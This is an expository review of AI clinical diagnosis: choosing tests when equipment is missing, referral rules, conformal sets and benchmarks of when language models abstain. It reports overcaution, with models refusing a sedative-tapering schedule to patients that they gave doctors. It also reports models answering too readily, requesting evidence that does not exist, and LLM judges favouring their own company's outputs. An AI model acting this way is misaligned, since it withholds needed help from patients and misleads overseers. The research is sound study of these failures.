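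Tests are often temporarily unavailable. *A cross-sectional study of essential surgical, obstetric, and anaesthesia care capacity* rated tests at Fiji's public hospitals as always, occasionally or never available. Of the 15 smaller hospitals, only nine always had a complete blood count, one of the most basic laboratory tests. *Access barriers to in vitro diagnostics* lists unstable supply chains, poor maintenance and staff shortages among the reasons poorer countries lack laboratory tests, so a hospital can own a machine and still be unable to use it.

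When something about the patient prevents an examination, that can itself help with the diagnosis. If the woman with memory trouble is too agitated to lie still in a scanner, the hospital can't get the scan, but her agitation is evidence about her condition. The lack of a scanner provides no such evidence, because it affects every patient at the hospital.

### A missing test can make an earlier one worthless

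Suppose tests A and B are as accurate as in the earlier example, and the losses are still 100 for a missed case and 25 for a needless treatment. Test A still costs 1, but B now costs 4, and the patient's probability of disease is only 5%.

| Plan | Average test cost | Expected loss from wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test and no treatment | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A alone | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B alone | 4 | 1.44 | 5.44 |
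| A, then B if A is positive | 3.09 | 1.08 | 4.17 |

If the hospital has both tests, the best plan is to start with A and follow a positive result with B. A positive A raises the probability of disease to only 9%, which is below the treatment threshold of 20%. Without B, the doctor would therefore not treat whatever A showed, and the cost of A would be wasted. The best first step is then to order no test, although the patient and test A are the same.

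The effect of losing a test depends on the patient. At the original 30% probability and B's original cost of 8, losing B raises the lowest total from 9.44 to 11.25, and A is still the right first test.

A greedy rule orders nothing in the 5% case whether or not the hospital has B. It misses the best plan when B is available, but it doesn't waste money on A when B is missing. A model that looks ahead finds the better plan, so it depends more on accurate information about which tests are available.

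### Removing a test before planning

One solution is to take unavailable tests off the menu before the model starts to plan. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of tests that the hospital can run, the look-ahead calculation becomes

$$V(s, \mathcal{A}) = \min\left\{\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,Y) \mid s],\ \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left(c(a) + \mathbb{E}_o[V((s,a,o), \mathcal{A})]\right)\right\}$$

The list of available examinations appears on both sides of the equation, so it affects the estimated value of every later step as well as the next choice. With B off the list, the total is 6 for ordering A and 5 for stopping, so the model chooses the lower total and stops. OpenClinicalAI, the Alzheimer's system, also chooses only among tests that the hospital can run.

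The menu can affect the stopping rule too. In *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a language model works through a patient's record, and a separate program must approve its attempt to finish. The program checks that the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few diseases and that the model has looked at enough of the record. It measures the second condition as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{available sections that the model has queried}}{\text{all available sections}}$$

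The formula counts only available sections, so the model doesn't have to keep searching for results that do not exist. But when few sections are available, reading all of them may still provide only weak evidence. At a hospital that offers only blood tests, a model could read every result, become overconfident and be allowed to finish without the one scan that would settle the diagnosis.

### Finding out after the order

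Some benchmarks let a model order tests that are missing from the patient's record. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 2,428 real consultations with general practitioners (GPs), the simulation reports that the result of such a test is unavailable. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6-luna had to choose ten tests in DynamicDx, 25.1% of its orders returned nothing, compared with 3.8% for a fixed checklist.

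A failed order can waste a night in a hospital, compared with one turn in a simulation. By then, the model may already have ordered tests that made sense only as part of the full plan. In the 5% example, if the hospital reports that B is unavailable only after A comes back positive, the 1 spent on A is wasted.

These benchmarks are a poor test of how models cope with missing equipment. An examination is often missing from a record because the doctor chose not to order it, rather than because the hospital couldn't run it.

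Sometimes the model cannot know in advance whether a test will be available. Suppose B works on a fraction $q$ of days, and the model finds out only after A. Starting with A then has an expected total of

$$4.17\,q + 6\,(1 - q)$$

Ordering A has an expected total below 5, the total for doing nothing, only if B works on at least 55% of days. If B works on 70% of days, the expected total is 4.72. Calling the laboratory before ordering A to check that B is working would lower it to 4.42, so the call is worth making if it costs less than 0.30.

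### Replacing the missing test

If B is unavailable, another test may be able to replace it. Suppose the hospital has test C, which costs 2 and has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. C is less accurate than B, but running A, and then C if A is positive, gives a total of 4.43, which is still better than doing nothing. If C's specificity were only 80%, the total would be 5.62, and the hospital should not test at all.

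When the hospital cannot run a test, a model has to recalculate the whole plan rather than move to the next test on its original ranking, because a weaker substitute can also change whether the first test is worth doing. Some systems cannot substitute tests. Wu and Rus's controller cannot replace the test that the language model proposes, so if the hospital couldn't run that test, the controller could only stop or defer.

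### Sending the patient elsewhere

Another hospital may have the missing test. Sometimes a blood sample can be sent there instead of the patient, but Yadav and colleagues found that this was rare. The median share of sites that sent samples away was 6.6% for tuberculosis and 1.6% for basic blood chemistry. A hospital that has a scanner but nobody to read the scans can use teleradiology, which means sending the images to a specialist elsewhere. In May 2026, the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a resolution to expand teleradiology, according to the International Society of Radiology (ISR, 2026). Teleradiology wouldn't help the woman who needs a PET scan, because she has to travel to a hospital that has a PET scanner.

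A model can treat that journey as one more action. Let $D$ be the cost of a transfer, including travel, discomfort and delay. In the 5% example, about 52% of patients test positive on A and would need to travel for B, so the total for the plan is

$$4.17 + 0.52\,D$$

This is better than doing nothing if $D$ is below about 1.6. For a patient who already has a positive A, no treatment has an expected loss of 9.09, while sending them for B has a total of 5.59 plus $D$, so the transfer is worthwhile if $D$ is below 3.5. If $D$ is 2.5, the hospital should not start testing patients like this, but should send anyone who arrives with a positive A for B.

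The delay also depends on how many other patients need the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes including available resources in the model's state and limiting the total use of each one. Under such a limit, scanning one patient can leave no slot for another. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) simulated this competition in a children's heart-ultrasound unit. When rooms and staff were scarce, reserving a room and a sonographer for fetal scans lengthened waiting times overall. A policy trained by reinforcement learning did no better than the middle of the fixed rules' range.

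Sometimes another hospital already has the result, and asking for it can cost much less than repeating the test. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a benchmark of real emergency visits for chest pain, includes cases that no model could solve from the record because the decisive evidence came from care elsewhere or from images that only the radiologist saw.

Language models do not yet seem good at judging what a clinic can handle. In GPAgentBench-2K, a model can refer a patient to a specialist, and the benchmark penalises both missed and needless referrals. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy (70.0%) but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed it. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of necessary referrals but failed to manage 71.8% of the patients the GP could have treated. Chen and colleagues warn that the correct answers depend on the referral norms of the institutions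 that supplied the cases, so some of these errors may reflect local practice.

A referral also ends the case in this benchmark. The patient never returns with a scan result, and the model doesn't have to weigh the journey against the benefit, so the benchmark doesn't test transferring a patient for a single examination.

### One policy for many hospitals?

A developer could train a policy with every test available, then hide the tests a hospital cannot run when the policy is used there. This method, called masking at run time, requires no new training and prevents the policy from ordering unavailable tests. But the policy's estimates are still based on full equipment. In the 5% example, its estimated total for starting with A is 4.17. Masking B does not change that estimate, so the policy still orders A and then has to stop, even if the result is positive.

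The alternative is to train on many equipment lists. For each practice patient, the developer draws a list of available tests, gives it to the policy and reveals only results from tests on that list. The policy can then learn that A leads to 4.17 with B and to 6 without it. There are far too many possible lists to train on them all, so the policy has to generalise from a small sample. Equipment in real hospitals follows more predictable patterns. A site with an MRI scanner usually also has basic blood tests, for example, so the developer can draw realistic lists.

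The policy must receive the list of available examinations as an input. Suppose half the practice hospitals have B and the policy cannot tell which ones. Starting with A then leads to an average total of 5.09, so the policy learns never to order A, which is the wrong choice at every hospital that has B.

The predictor is easier to reuse than the policy because masked training prepares it for any set of results. Meng and colleagues keep their predictor fixed while comparing acquisition policies. A developer could also keep the predictor and retrain only the policy for a new group of hospitals.

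A direct comparison of the two approaches, with the same patients and the same tests removed, still seems to be missing from the literature. The closest results from 2025 and 2026 concern other kinds of change:

- Chen and colleagues tested DoctorAgent-RL, a model trained only to ask questions and diagnose, on a menu that also included physical examinations, laboratory tests, treatment and referral. Its accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 40.4% for the model it was built from, and it spent 36.7% of its turns repeating questions. Training on a short menu did not prepare it for a longer one, but losing equipment is the opposite change.
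- *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) evaluates a trained model on cases from four centres, three of them outside its training data. The patients and clinical settings differ between centres, so the results cannot isolate the effect of equipment.
- *Learning-To-Measure* uses one policy for new prediction tasks without retraining it. A similar design might cope with new equipment lists, provided that the training data include enough combinations of tests.
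- *Deconfounded Bellman Planning for Budgeted Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) presents a look-ahead method that also addresses differences in patients and units of measurement between hospitals. It is meant for cases in which a test of little value by itself shows whether a later one is worth doing, which is how A and B work in the 5% example.

Masking is probably good enough when the missing test has a close substitute or rarely affects earlier choices. When a plan depends on a follow-up test, training with equipment lists should work better, but that prediction is based on the arithmetic and still needs a trial.

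### Who keeps the list up to date?

To plan well, a model needs data on which tests are available today, when they run, what they cost and how long the results take. It also needs the accuracy of the local version of each test, the reasons a patient might be unable to have it, and the nearest other site that offers it.

Official lists describe the tests a clinic should have, which may differ from the tests it does have. The WHO's list of essential laboratory tests recommends tests for each type of health-care setting (Aceves Capri, 2024, *WHO model list of essential in vitro diagnostics*). Its fifth edition was online by March 2026 (Prat, 2026, *World Health Organization Update*), and WHO's *Selection of essential in vitro diagnostics at country level* helps countries adapt it.

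Inspections are more reliable. *Design and implementation of a multi-country targeted health facility assessment* describes an inspection that checks for 27 essential tests at sites with a laboratory and 11 at sites without one. But an inspection can soon be out of date, and equipment can become less available over time. Yadav and colleagues found that median availability in Tanzania's hospitals fell by 15.1 percentage points between 2006 and 2014, even though it rose in the country's clinics.

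The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening medical imaging capacity* (2025) calls for data on which imaging equipment exists and whether it works. Such data can help a government decide where to put a scanner, but a national database is unlikely to show that a machine broke this afternoon. The laboratory and radiology staff know this, so the hospital has to maintain the list of available examinations, ideally through the systems it already uses to book tests and report results. Each entry should show when someone last confirmed it.

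An outdated list can cause two kinds of error. If it includes B when B is broken, the model orders A for nothing, and the total in the 5% example is 6 instead of 5. If it leaves out B after a repair, the model orders no tests, and the total is 5 instead of 4.17. The second error adds slightly less to the total per patient but may last much longer. Staff discover the first error when an order for B fails, but they get no such signal of the second because the model never orders a test that is missing from its list.

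## When should a model return "unknown" instead of a diagnosis?

Some patients still have no clear diagnosis after a hospital has run every useful examination it can. The model can give its best guess or return "unknown". The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do and how much a referral would help. The benefit of a referral depends on why the case is still unclear.

### Three reasons a case stays unclear

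Suppose three women at the district hospital have memory trouble. After all the local tests, the model gives each of them a 50% probability of Alzheimer's disease and a 50% probability of vascular dementia, which comes from damaged blood vessels in the brain. The reasons for the doubt are different:

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An unavailable test would supply the evidence | A PET scan would settle the diagnosis | A trip to the scanner |
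| No existing test would remove the uncertainty | Every scan shows mild signs of both diseases | Follow-up, and care that suits either disease |
| The condition is outside the model's list | The woman has a rare inflammation of the brain | A clinician who considers other diseases |

A single confidence score does not distinguish these cases, because it is 50% in all three. It shows how the model divides probability among the diseases on its list, but not why the division is even. The score can also be high when the patient has an unlisted condition. If the inflammation looks more like Alzheimer's than like vascular dementia, the model might report 95% for Alzheimer's.

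For a similar reason, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, criticise evaluations of language models that offer a single "abstain" option. That option groups patients who need another examination with those who need a clinician.

A model can separate the first two causes by calculating the value of every existing test, including those the hospital cannot run. If an unavailable test, such as a PET scan, would be worth doing, the problem is a missing test. Otherwise, the uncertainty would remain at any hospital. This calculation assumes that the true disease is on the model's list. Detecting an unlisted condition requires a separate check of how closely the patient resembles anyone in the training data, using OpenMax or another open-set method.

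*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty scores depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. An uncertainty threshold for returning "unknown" that works in cardiology may therefore let through more errors in neurology.

### When does a referral cost less than an answer?

Chow's rule says to refer the patient when the expected loss of the best available answer is higher than the cost of referral, $r$:

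$$\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d, Y) \mid s] > r$$

The engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule for when machines that read printed characters should decline to identify one. Applied to diagnosis, if every error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of $r$, the model should return "unknown" and refer the patient whenever the probability of the top diagnosis is below $1 - r$.

The earlier patient has a 30% probability of disease, and a missed case costs 100 while a needless treatment costs 25. The hospital can run test A for 1 but does not have test B. Suppose a referral costs 12.

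| Result of A | Probability of disease | Expected loss of the best answer | Cost of referral | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45% | 13.8 (treat) | 12 | Refer |
| Negative | 4% | 4.1 (do not treat) | 12 | Answer |

Of every 1,000 such patients, 635 test positive and 365 test negative, so the expected total is

$$1 + 0.635 \times 12 + 0.365 \times 4.1 \approx 10.12$$

If the model had to answer every time, the total would be 11.25. With test B available it would be 9.44, so the option to refer recovers more than half of what the hospital loses without B.

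The option to refer also changes which tests are worth doing. Without it, test A reduces the total from 17.5 to 11.25. With it, the hospital could refer everyone immediately for 12, and A reduces this only to 10.12. If A cost more than 2.88 instead of 1, the hospital should refer the patient without doing the test. A model that chooses tests as if it had to give a diagnosis, with referral added only as a final step, can therefore order tests that aren't worth their cost.

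With these losses, referral is best when the probability of disease is between 12% and 52%. A patient who is 85% likely to be healthy, and so has a 15% probability of disease, should go to a specialist, while a patient with a 55% probability of disease should be treated locally. A single confidence threshold would get at least one of these patients wrong. Chow's rule uses such a threshold, which is optimal only when all errors carry the same loss.

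The rule also depends on calibration. If an overconfident model reports a 60% probability of disease after a positive A, treating seems to cost only 10, so the model recommends treatment for a patient it should have referred.

The cost of referral depends on the reason for the doubt. If another hospital can run B, the test and the remaining errors come to 10.9 after a positive A, so a total of 12 leaves about 1.1 for the journey and the delay. If no existing test would help, referral leads to the same expected loss of 13.8 plus the cost of the journey, so the patient is better off being treated at the first hospital. If the patient's condition is not on the list, the figure of 13.8 is wrong because the model calculated it from probabilities that leave out the true disease, and Chow's rule does not detect this error.

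### How many errors does referral avoid?

A developer can rank patients by the model's confidence, let the model diagnose only those above a threshold, and measure the error rate among them. Repeating this for every threshold gives a curve of error rate against coverage, the share of patients the model diagnoses. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls as coverage falls, whereas a score no better than random gives a flat curve.

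Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, give two points on such a curve for Decision2Care, a system for emergency care. Decision2Care writes no text. At each step, its model assigns a probability to every option on a menu, and a simple program carries out the most probable one. After the work-up, the system asks the model one more yes-or-no question: whether the proposed diagnosis is the right one. The probability of "yes" is the confidence score. In one run on 546 admissions with 12 diseases, the results were:

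| Rule | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 100% | 71 of 546 (13.0%) |
| Answer if confidence is at least 0.70 | 49.3% | 4 of 269 (1.5%) |

The threshold sent 277 cases to review. The diagnosis was wrong in 67 of them and right in 210, so the hospital would review about three correct diagnoses for each error it caught. If reviewers corrected every error, the reviews would be worthwhile as long as each cost less than 24% of what an error costs.

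Coverage differed widely between diseases. The system gave a diagnosis in 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases, and all 130 were correct. It gave one in only 35% of the other 398 admissions. A hospital with a smaller share of appendicitis patients would therefore have lower coverage at the same threshold.

### What does a conformal guarantee cover?

Conformal prediction can guarantee a chosen error rate, which a confidence threshold alone does not, but it returns a set of possible diseases instead of one. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to measure how uncertain language models are about medical exam questions.

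The method needs calibration patients, people with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. For each of them, the simplest version computes

$$s(x, y) = 1 - f(x)_y$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the true disease $y$. The developer then finds the cut-off $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. A new patient's set contains every disease whose score is within the cut-off:

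$$C(x) = \{y : s(x, y) \leq \hat{q}\}, \qquad P(y \in C(x)) \geq 0.9$$

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the set includes every disease with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the woman with memory trouble 55% for Alzheimer's, 30% for vascular dementia and less than 15% for every other disease, her set contains those two diseases. A hospital could have the model name a diagnosis when the set contains one disease, and order another test or return "unknown" when it contains several.

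The method guarantees that the set will contain the true disease for at least 90% of patients on average, but not for each disease separately. If 10% of patients have a rare disease, the method can omit it every time and still meet the guarantee by including the true disease for everyone else.

Even when the 90% guarantee holds, more than 10% of the model's diagnoses can be wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a set with one disease, and the other 400 get larger sets that all contain the right answer. The 100 permitted misses could then all fall among the 600 patients who receive a diagnosis, and about 17% of those diagnoses would be wrong.

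The guarantee does not hold when new patients differ from the calibration patients. The district hospital could not rely on a cut-off set at a hospital with a PET scanner, because its patients have less evidence in their records. The cut-off is also unreliable if the calibration patients had every test but a policy picks only a few for new patients. The developer should run the same policy, including its stopping rule, on the calibration patients.

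Unlisted diseases are also a problem for this method, because a set can contain only diseases on the list. If 5% of new patients have an unlisted disease and the calibration group had none, a 90% guarantee for the other patients becomes a guarantee of only 85.5% across all new patients.

### Which clinician receives the case?

Chow's rule uses one referral cost for every patient, but the benefit of a referral depends on who receives it. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well that clinician would do. The model defers when

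$$\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d, Y) \mid s] > c_h + \mathbb{E}[L(D_h, Y) \mid s]$$

where $D_h$ is the clinician's decision and $c_h$ is the cost of the clinician's time.

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its diagnosis for one patient with a tremor and another with a rash. The local doctor correctly diagnoses about 90% of such tremors but only 60% of such rashes. If all errors are equally harmful and the doctor's time costs little, the model should refer the tremor to the doctor by returning "unknown" and diagnose the rash itself. A threshold on the model's confidence alone can't separate the two cases, because the confidence is the same in both.

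CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an early medical system that learned from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians. Bao and colleagues cite it, but their system decides when to defer from its confidence alone, without estimating how well the clinician would do.

Sending uncertain cases to clinicians may add few correct diagnoses. Decision2Care was right in 76% of the 277 cases it would have sent to review, leaving 67 errors. In an earlier study, four physicians correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions from a related set of cases. If clinicians did no better than that on the referred cases, reviewing all 277 would add only about five correct diagnoses. The comparison is rough because the physicians worked on a different mix of cases and took the history from a simulated patient. The simulation of referral also included no clinicians,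 so it cannot show how many of the 67 errors they would have corrected.

Learning to defer to a clinician needs records of that clinician's decisions on similar patients. These records contain only the cases that reached the clinician, so they have the same selection problem as records of test results. They also become less useful when the staff change.

### Systems that must give an answer

Many systems cannot return "unknown". Meng and colleagues trained a policy that keeps choosing tests until the remaining budget cannot cover another. The predictor then returns the most probable disease, however low its probability. The researchers left out a stop action because each patient has a separate budget, so money saved on one patient could not improve the diagnosis of another. That explains why the policy doesn't stop early, but it doesn't justify returning a disease when the evidence is weak.

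Decision2Care also ends every work-up with a diagnosis. It stops when "final diagnosis" is the most probable choice, when no other actions remain, or after 30 actions. It then picks a code from the standard classification of diseases. In 97% of work-ups, the system selected "final diagnosis" before it ran out of options, but these patients came from a well-equipped Boston hospital. At each step, the model also outputs whether the findings are sufficient to name the diagnosis with high confidence. The system records this output but does not use it.

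The confidence score is therefore the only safeguard, and it comes after the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues tested it by removing or changing evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy on all cases | Cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 86.5% | 49.7% | 98.5% (one run) |
| No patient history | 59.4% | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Decisive results replaced with normal ones | 22.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |

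Without the history, the system made many more errors, but it kept fewer cases and was still right about nearly all of those it kept. With false normal results, it sent almost every case to review, yet about one in six of the diagnoses it kept was wrong. That figure comes from only 20 to 25 kept cases per run.

A missing test can also make the system too confident. In one of the four high-confidence errors, a patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system never ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. An ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted that diagnosis. When the researchers added the enzyme result, the system kept the wrong diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to review.

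EviDx, a language-model system by Zeng and colleagues, marks missing data as "None" on the menu and tells the model not to request it. A program must also approve the model's attempts to finish. In one case of intestinal bleeding, this program blocked a wrong early answer. The model then reviewed more evidence and correctly diagnosed Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine.

But the program's requirements loosen as the case goes on. After the fifth step, the maximum entropy it accepts rises by 0.05 bits per step. After the tenth, the share of the record that the model must have read falls by one percentage point per step, to a minimum of 10%. By the limit of 50 steps, the program accepts 2.25 bits more entropy than at the start, which is more than the 2 bits of entropy for four equally likely diseases. At the limit, EviDx returns a final diagnosis even if the requirements are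 still not met.

Zeng and colleagues relax the rules so that the model doesn't search forever when a record contains little evidence. Returning "unknown" would also end the search, but the form for finishing a case requires a primary diagnosis. The model can mark its confidence as low to warn the reader, but this doesn't refer the patient elsewhere.

### Do language models notice that decisive information is missing?

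A language model can write "I don't know" without any special design, so researchers have tested whether it does so at the right times.

One way to test whether a model abstains when it should is to remove the correct answer from a question's options, which resembles a patient having a disease outside the model's list. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026), models answer medical exam questions in which "I abstain" is the only safe choice, and they almost never choose it.

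Another way to test whether models abstain when they should is to remove evidence from the question. Machcha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini delete the details that determine the answer to each exam question. They then compared models' responses to the original and shortened questions, with and without an option to abstain. Adding the option raised the models' uncertainty and rate of abstention far more than deleting the details did. If the models recognised missing evidence, deleting the details should have had the larger effect. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

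Models show the same weakness on general tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with no known answer and questions that leave out necessary details. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem cannot be solved, but often answer anyway. If so, making better use of those signals may be part of the remedy.

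Exam questions are unlike a conversation with a patient. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good response would point out the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. On a sample of 50 responses, the share that were too definite depended heavily on who judged them:

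| Judge | All 50 responses | 28 responses with clinical information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Four language models, average | 24% | 21% |
| Majority of three clinicians | 46% | 50% |

The second column is the fairer test because many of the shortened conversations could still be answered safely (14 of the 33 in the sample). Afrasyab was one of the three clinicians. The other two, who were independent, differed widely, rating 48% and 30% of all the responses as too definite, but both found more problems than the language models did on average. The models also tended to rate responses from their own company more highly, enough to change which model looked safest. A benchmark that uses a single model as its judge could therefore make overconfident answers look acceptable.

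A model that notices missing information can ask for it, but models do not always do this well. Yang and Wu report that MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, found that telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. In their own experiment, they gave three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence on 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 situations. In each one, a model could diagnose, ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of these situations, so the choice depended heavily on the model as well as the evidence.

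When given all the available evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more in 50% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. The models' input didn't show that nothing was left, so these requests were not necessarily mistakes. At a hospital, however, a model that kept requesting evidence when none was left would make no progress. It needs a list of available tests and the option to refer the patient.

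Yang and Wu also compared findings that Qwen requested with findings drawn at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after a requested finding, compared with 57% after a random one. But its diagnoses were no more accurate after requested findings (65%) than after random ones (67%). The requested information may have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable, although the study was too small to be sure of either effect.

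### Can a model look safe by refusing too much?

Telling a model to abstain more is one remedy for answering too readily, but a model that returns "unknown" for every patient is useless, even though it makes no diagnostic errors. In the two-test example, referring every patient costs 12, while always answering after test A costs 11.25. An error rate among answered cases can hide excessive abstention, so a fair evaluation also has to count the patients who got "unknown" but should have received an answer.

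One useful measure is the number of correct diagnoses as a share of all patients. Yang and Wu report it for Qwen with two sets of options. In the first, Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. In the second, it could diagnose, ask or defer. Their percentages correspond to these counts out of 200:

| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
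| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen gave 27 fewer correct diagnoses and avoided only two errors. Its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 77% to 72%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have kept accuracy at about 77%, so Qwen selected poorly which answers to withhold. Part of the fall came from cases where it requested evidence that did not exist.

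Another approach is to include cases that can be answered despite missing information. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 clinical scores, such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

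Suppose a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation has had a stroke. She already has three points, so her risk is high even if nobody knows whether she has diabetes. If she had never had a stroke and had neither heart failure nor high blood pressure, her total would be one without diabetes and two with it, so the right response would be "unable to determine". In general, if $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals still possible and $T$ is the threshold, the answer is known when

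$$S_{\min} \geq T \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < T$$

Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scores that it could explain correctly. The table gives the percentage of right responses with a basic prompt and with a cautious one, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to say when it was uncertain:

| Model | Answer known, basic → cautious | Answer not known, basic → cautious |
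|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 85 | 11 → 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 → 97 | 34 → 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 → 86 | 57 → 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 → 100 | 43 → 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 → 93 | 57 → 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 → 62 | 64 → 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 → 89 | 32 → 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 → 72 | 62 → 69 |

The models answered too readily much more often than they abstained needlessly. When the answer was not known, their usual mistake was to assume a plausible value for the missing item, for example that a patient doesn't have diabetes if it isn't mentioned. This caused 82% of all errors when the models reasoned step by step. Asking a model to check its own answer did not help.

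With the cautious prompt, six of the eight models in Watanabe and colleagues' study handled the unanswerable cases better without getting worse on the answerable ones. Only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 improved on the unanswerable cases but got worse on the answerable ones. These results don't fully support the study's conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably leads to more needless abstention. The study used only 94 cases, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

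A model may also withhold an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 60 clinical scenarios to measure the harm from leaving out necessary advice as well as from giving bad advice. In one example, a model gave a doctor a schedule for coming off benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, but refused to give it to a patient. When medical need conflicted with the models' safety training, their answers to laypeople included 13.1 percentage points fewer of the critical actions than their answers to doctors. There was no significant difference for other actions. A hospital can check a diagnostic model the same way by submitting each set of findings once as a doctor and once as a patient, then comparing how often it returns "unknown".

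## What happened when one system combined test choice, availability and an unknown result?

OpenClinicalAI, a system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, chooses examinations, allows for those a hospital cannot run and can return "unknown". Most other systems do only one or two of these things. OpenClinicalAI can identify only Alzheimer's disease and normal cognition, and should return "unknown" for all other patients. Huang and colleagues first described it in 2021, revised it in 2023 and published the final version in *Expert Systems with Applications* in February 2025.

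### The patients and the benchmark

The records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research study with 67 sites in the United States and Canada. Huang and colleagues used 9,593 visits by 2,127 people and treated each visit as a separate case. They sorted the information into 13 categories, including an interview, cognitive tests, MRI, two kinds of PET scan and spinal fluid analysis.

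Clinical AIBench is a benchmark built from these records, with a closed and an open setting. In the closed setting, every patient has either Alzheimer's or normal cognition. The open setting adds two groups that are missing from the training data. The first is people with mild cognitive impairment, who have measurable memory loss but not dementia. The second is people with significant memory concern, who worry about their memory but score normally on tests.

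| True group | Test visits | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 305 | Alzheimer's |
| Normal cognition | 411 | Normal |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 4,357 | Unknown |
| Significant memory concern | 280 | Unknown |

The training, validation and test sets contain 1,025, 73 and 1,460 people. Together that is 431 more than the number who took part, so at least 358 people must be in both the training and test sets. Huang and colleagues allow this when a person's diagnosis changed between visits, so someone can appear in the training set with normal cognition and in the test set with mild impairment. These people's training labels are wrong in the test, so the overlap probably made the test harder.

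### The prediction loop

The system starts with the interview and any records from earlier visits. A neural network gives a probability for each of the three labels and a score for each of the other 12 categories of examination. The program then follows these steps:

1. If the probability of Alzheimer's or normal cognition is at least 0.95, or that of "unknown" is at least 0.8, return that label.
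2. Otherwise, run every examination that the network recommends and the hospital can do, then go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, run the cheapest common examination that the hospital can do and the patient has not yet had at this visit, then go back to step 1.
4. If nothing is left, return "unknown".

Suppose the woman with memory trouble has had the interview and cognitive tests, and the network gives her 70% for Alzheimer's and 20% for "unknown", both below their thresholds. The network recommends a PET scan, which the district hospital cannot do, so the program uses a cheap test instead, perhaps a blood test. It continues testing until one label passes its threshold or the hospital has no more tests available.

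The network never receives the list of tests that the hospital can run. The program only checks each recommendation afterwards, so the network can recommend a test that is useful only if followed by a scan the hospital can't run. Step 3 also orders a test because it is cheap, even if the result couldn't change the diagnosis. The loop has no rule for stopping when further testing isn't worth its cost.

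The threshold of 0.95 is right under Chow's rule only if referring a patient costs a twentieth as much as a wrong diagnosis.

### A reward with no cost in it

To train the recommendations, Huang and colleagues measured how much extra results improved the diagnosis of past patients. For each visit, the program took every combination of the recorded examinations and predicted the diagnosis from each one. Whenever one combination contained all of another, it calculated a reward for the added examinations:

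$$r = (p'_y - p_y) + \sum_{k \neq y}(p_k - p'_k)$$

Here $y$ is the true diagnosis, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the extra results. Suppose a patient has Alzheimer's, and an MRI raises the probability of Alzheimer's from 60% to 75% and lowers the probability of normal cognition from 40% to 25%. The reward is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

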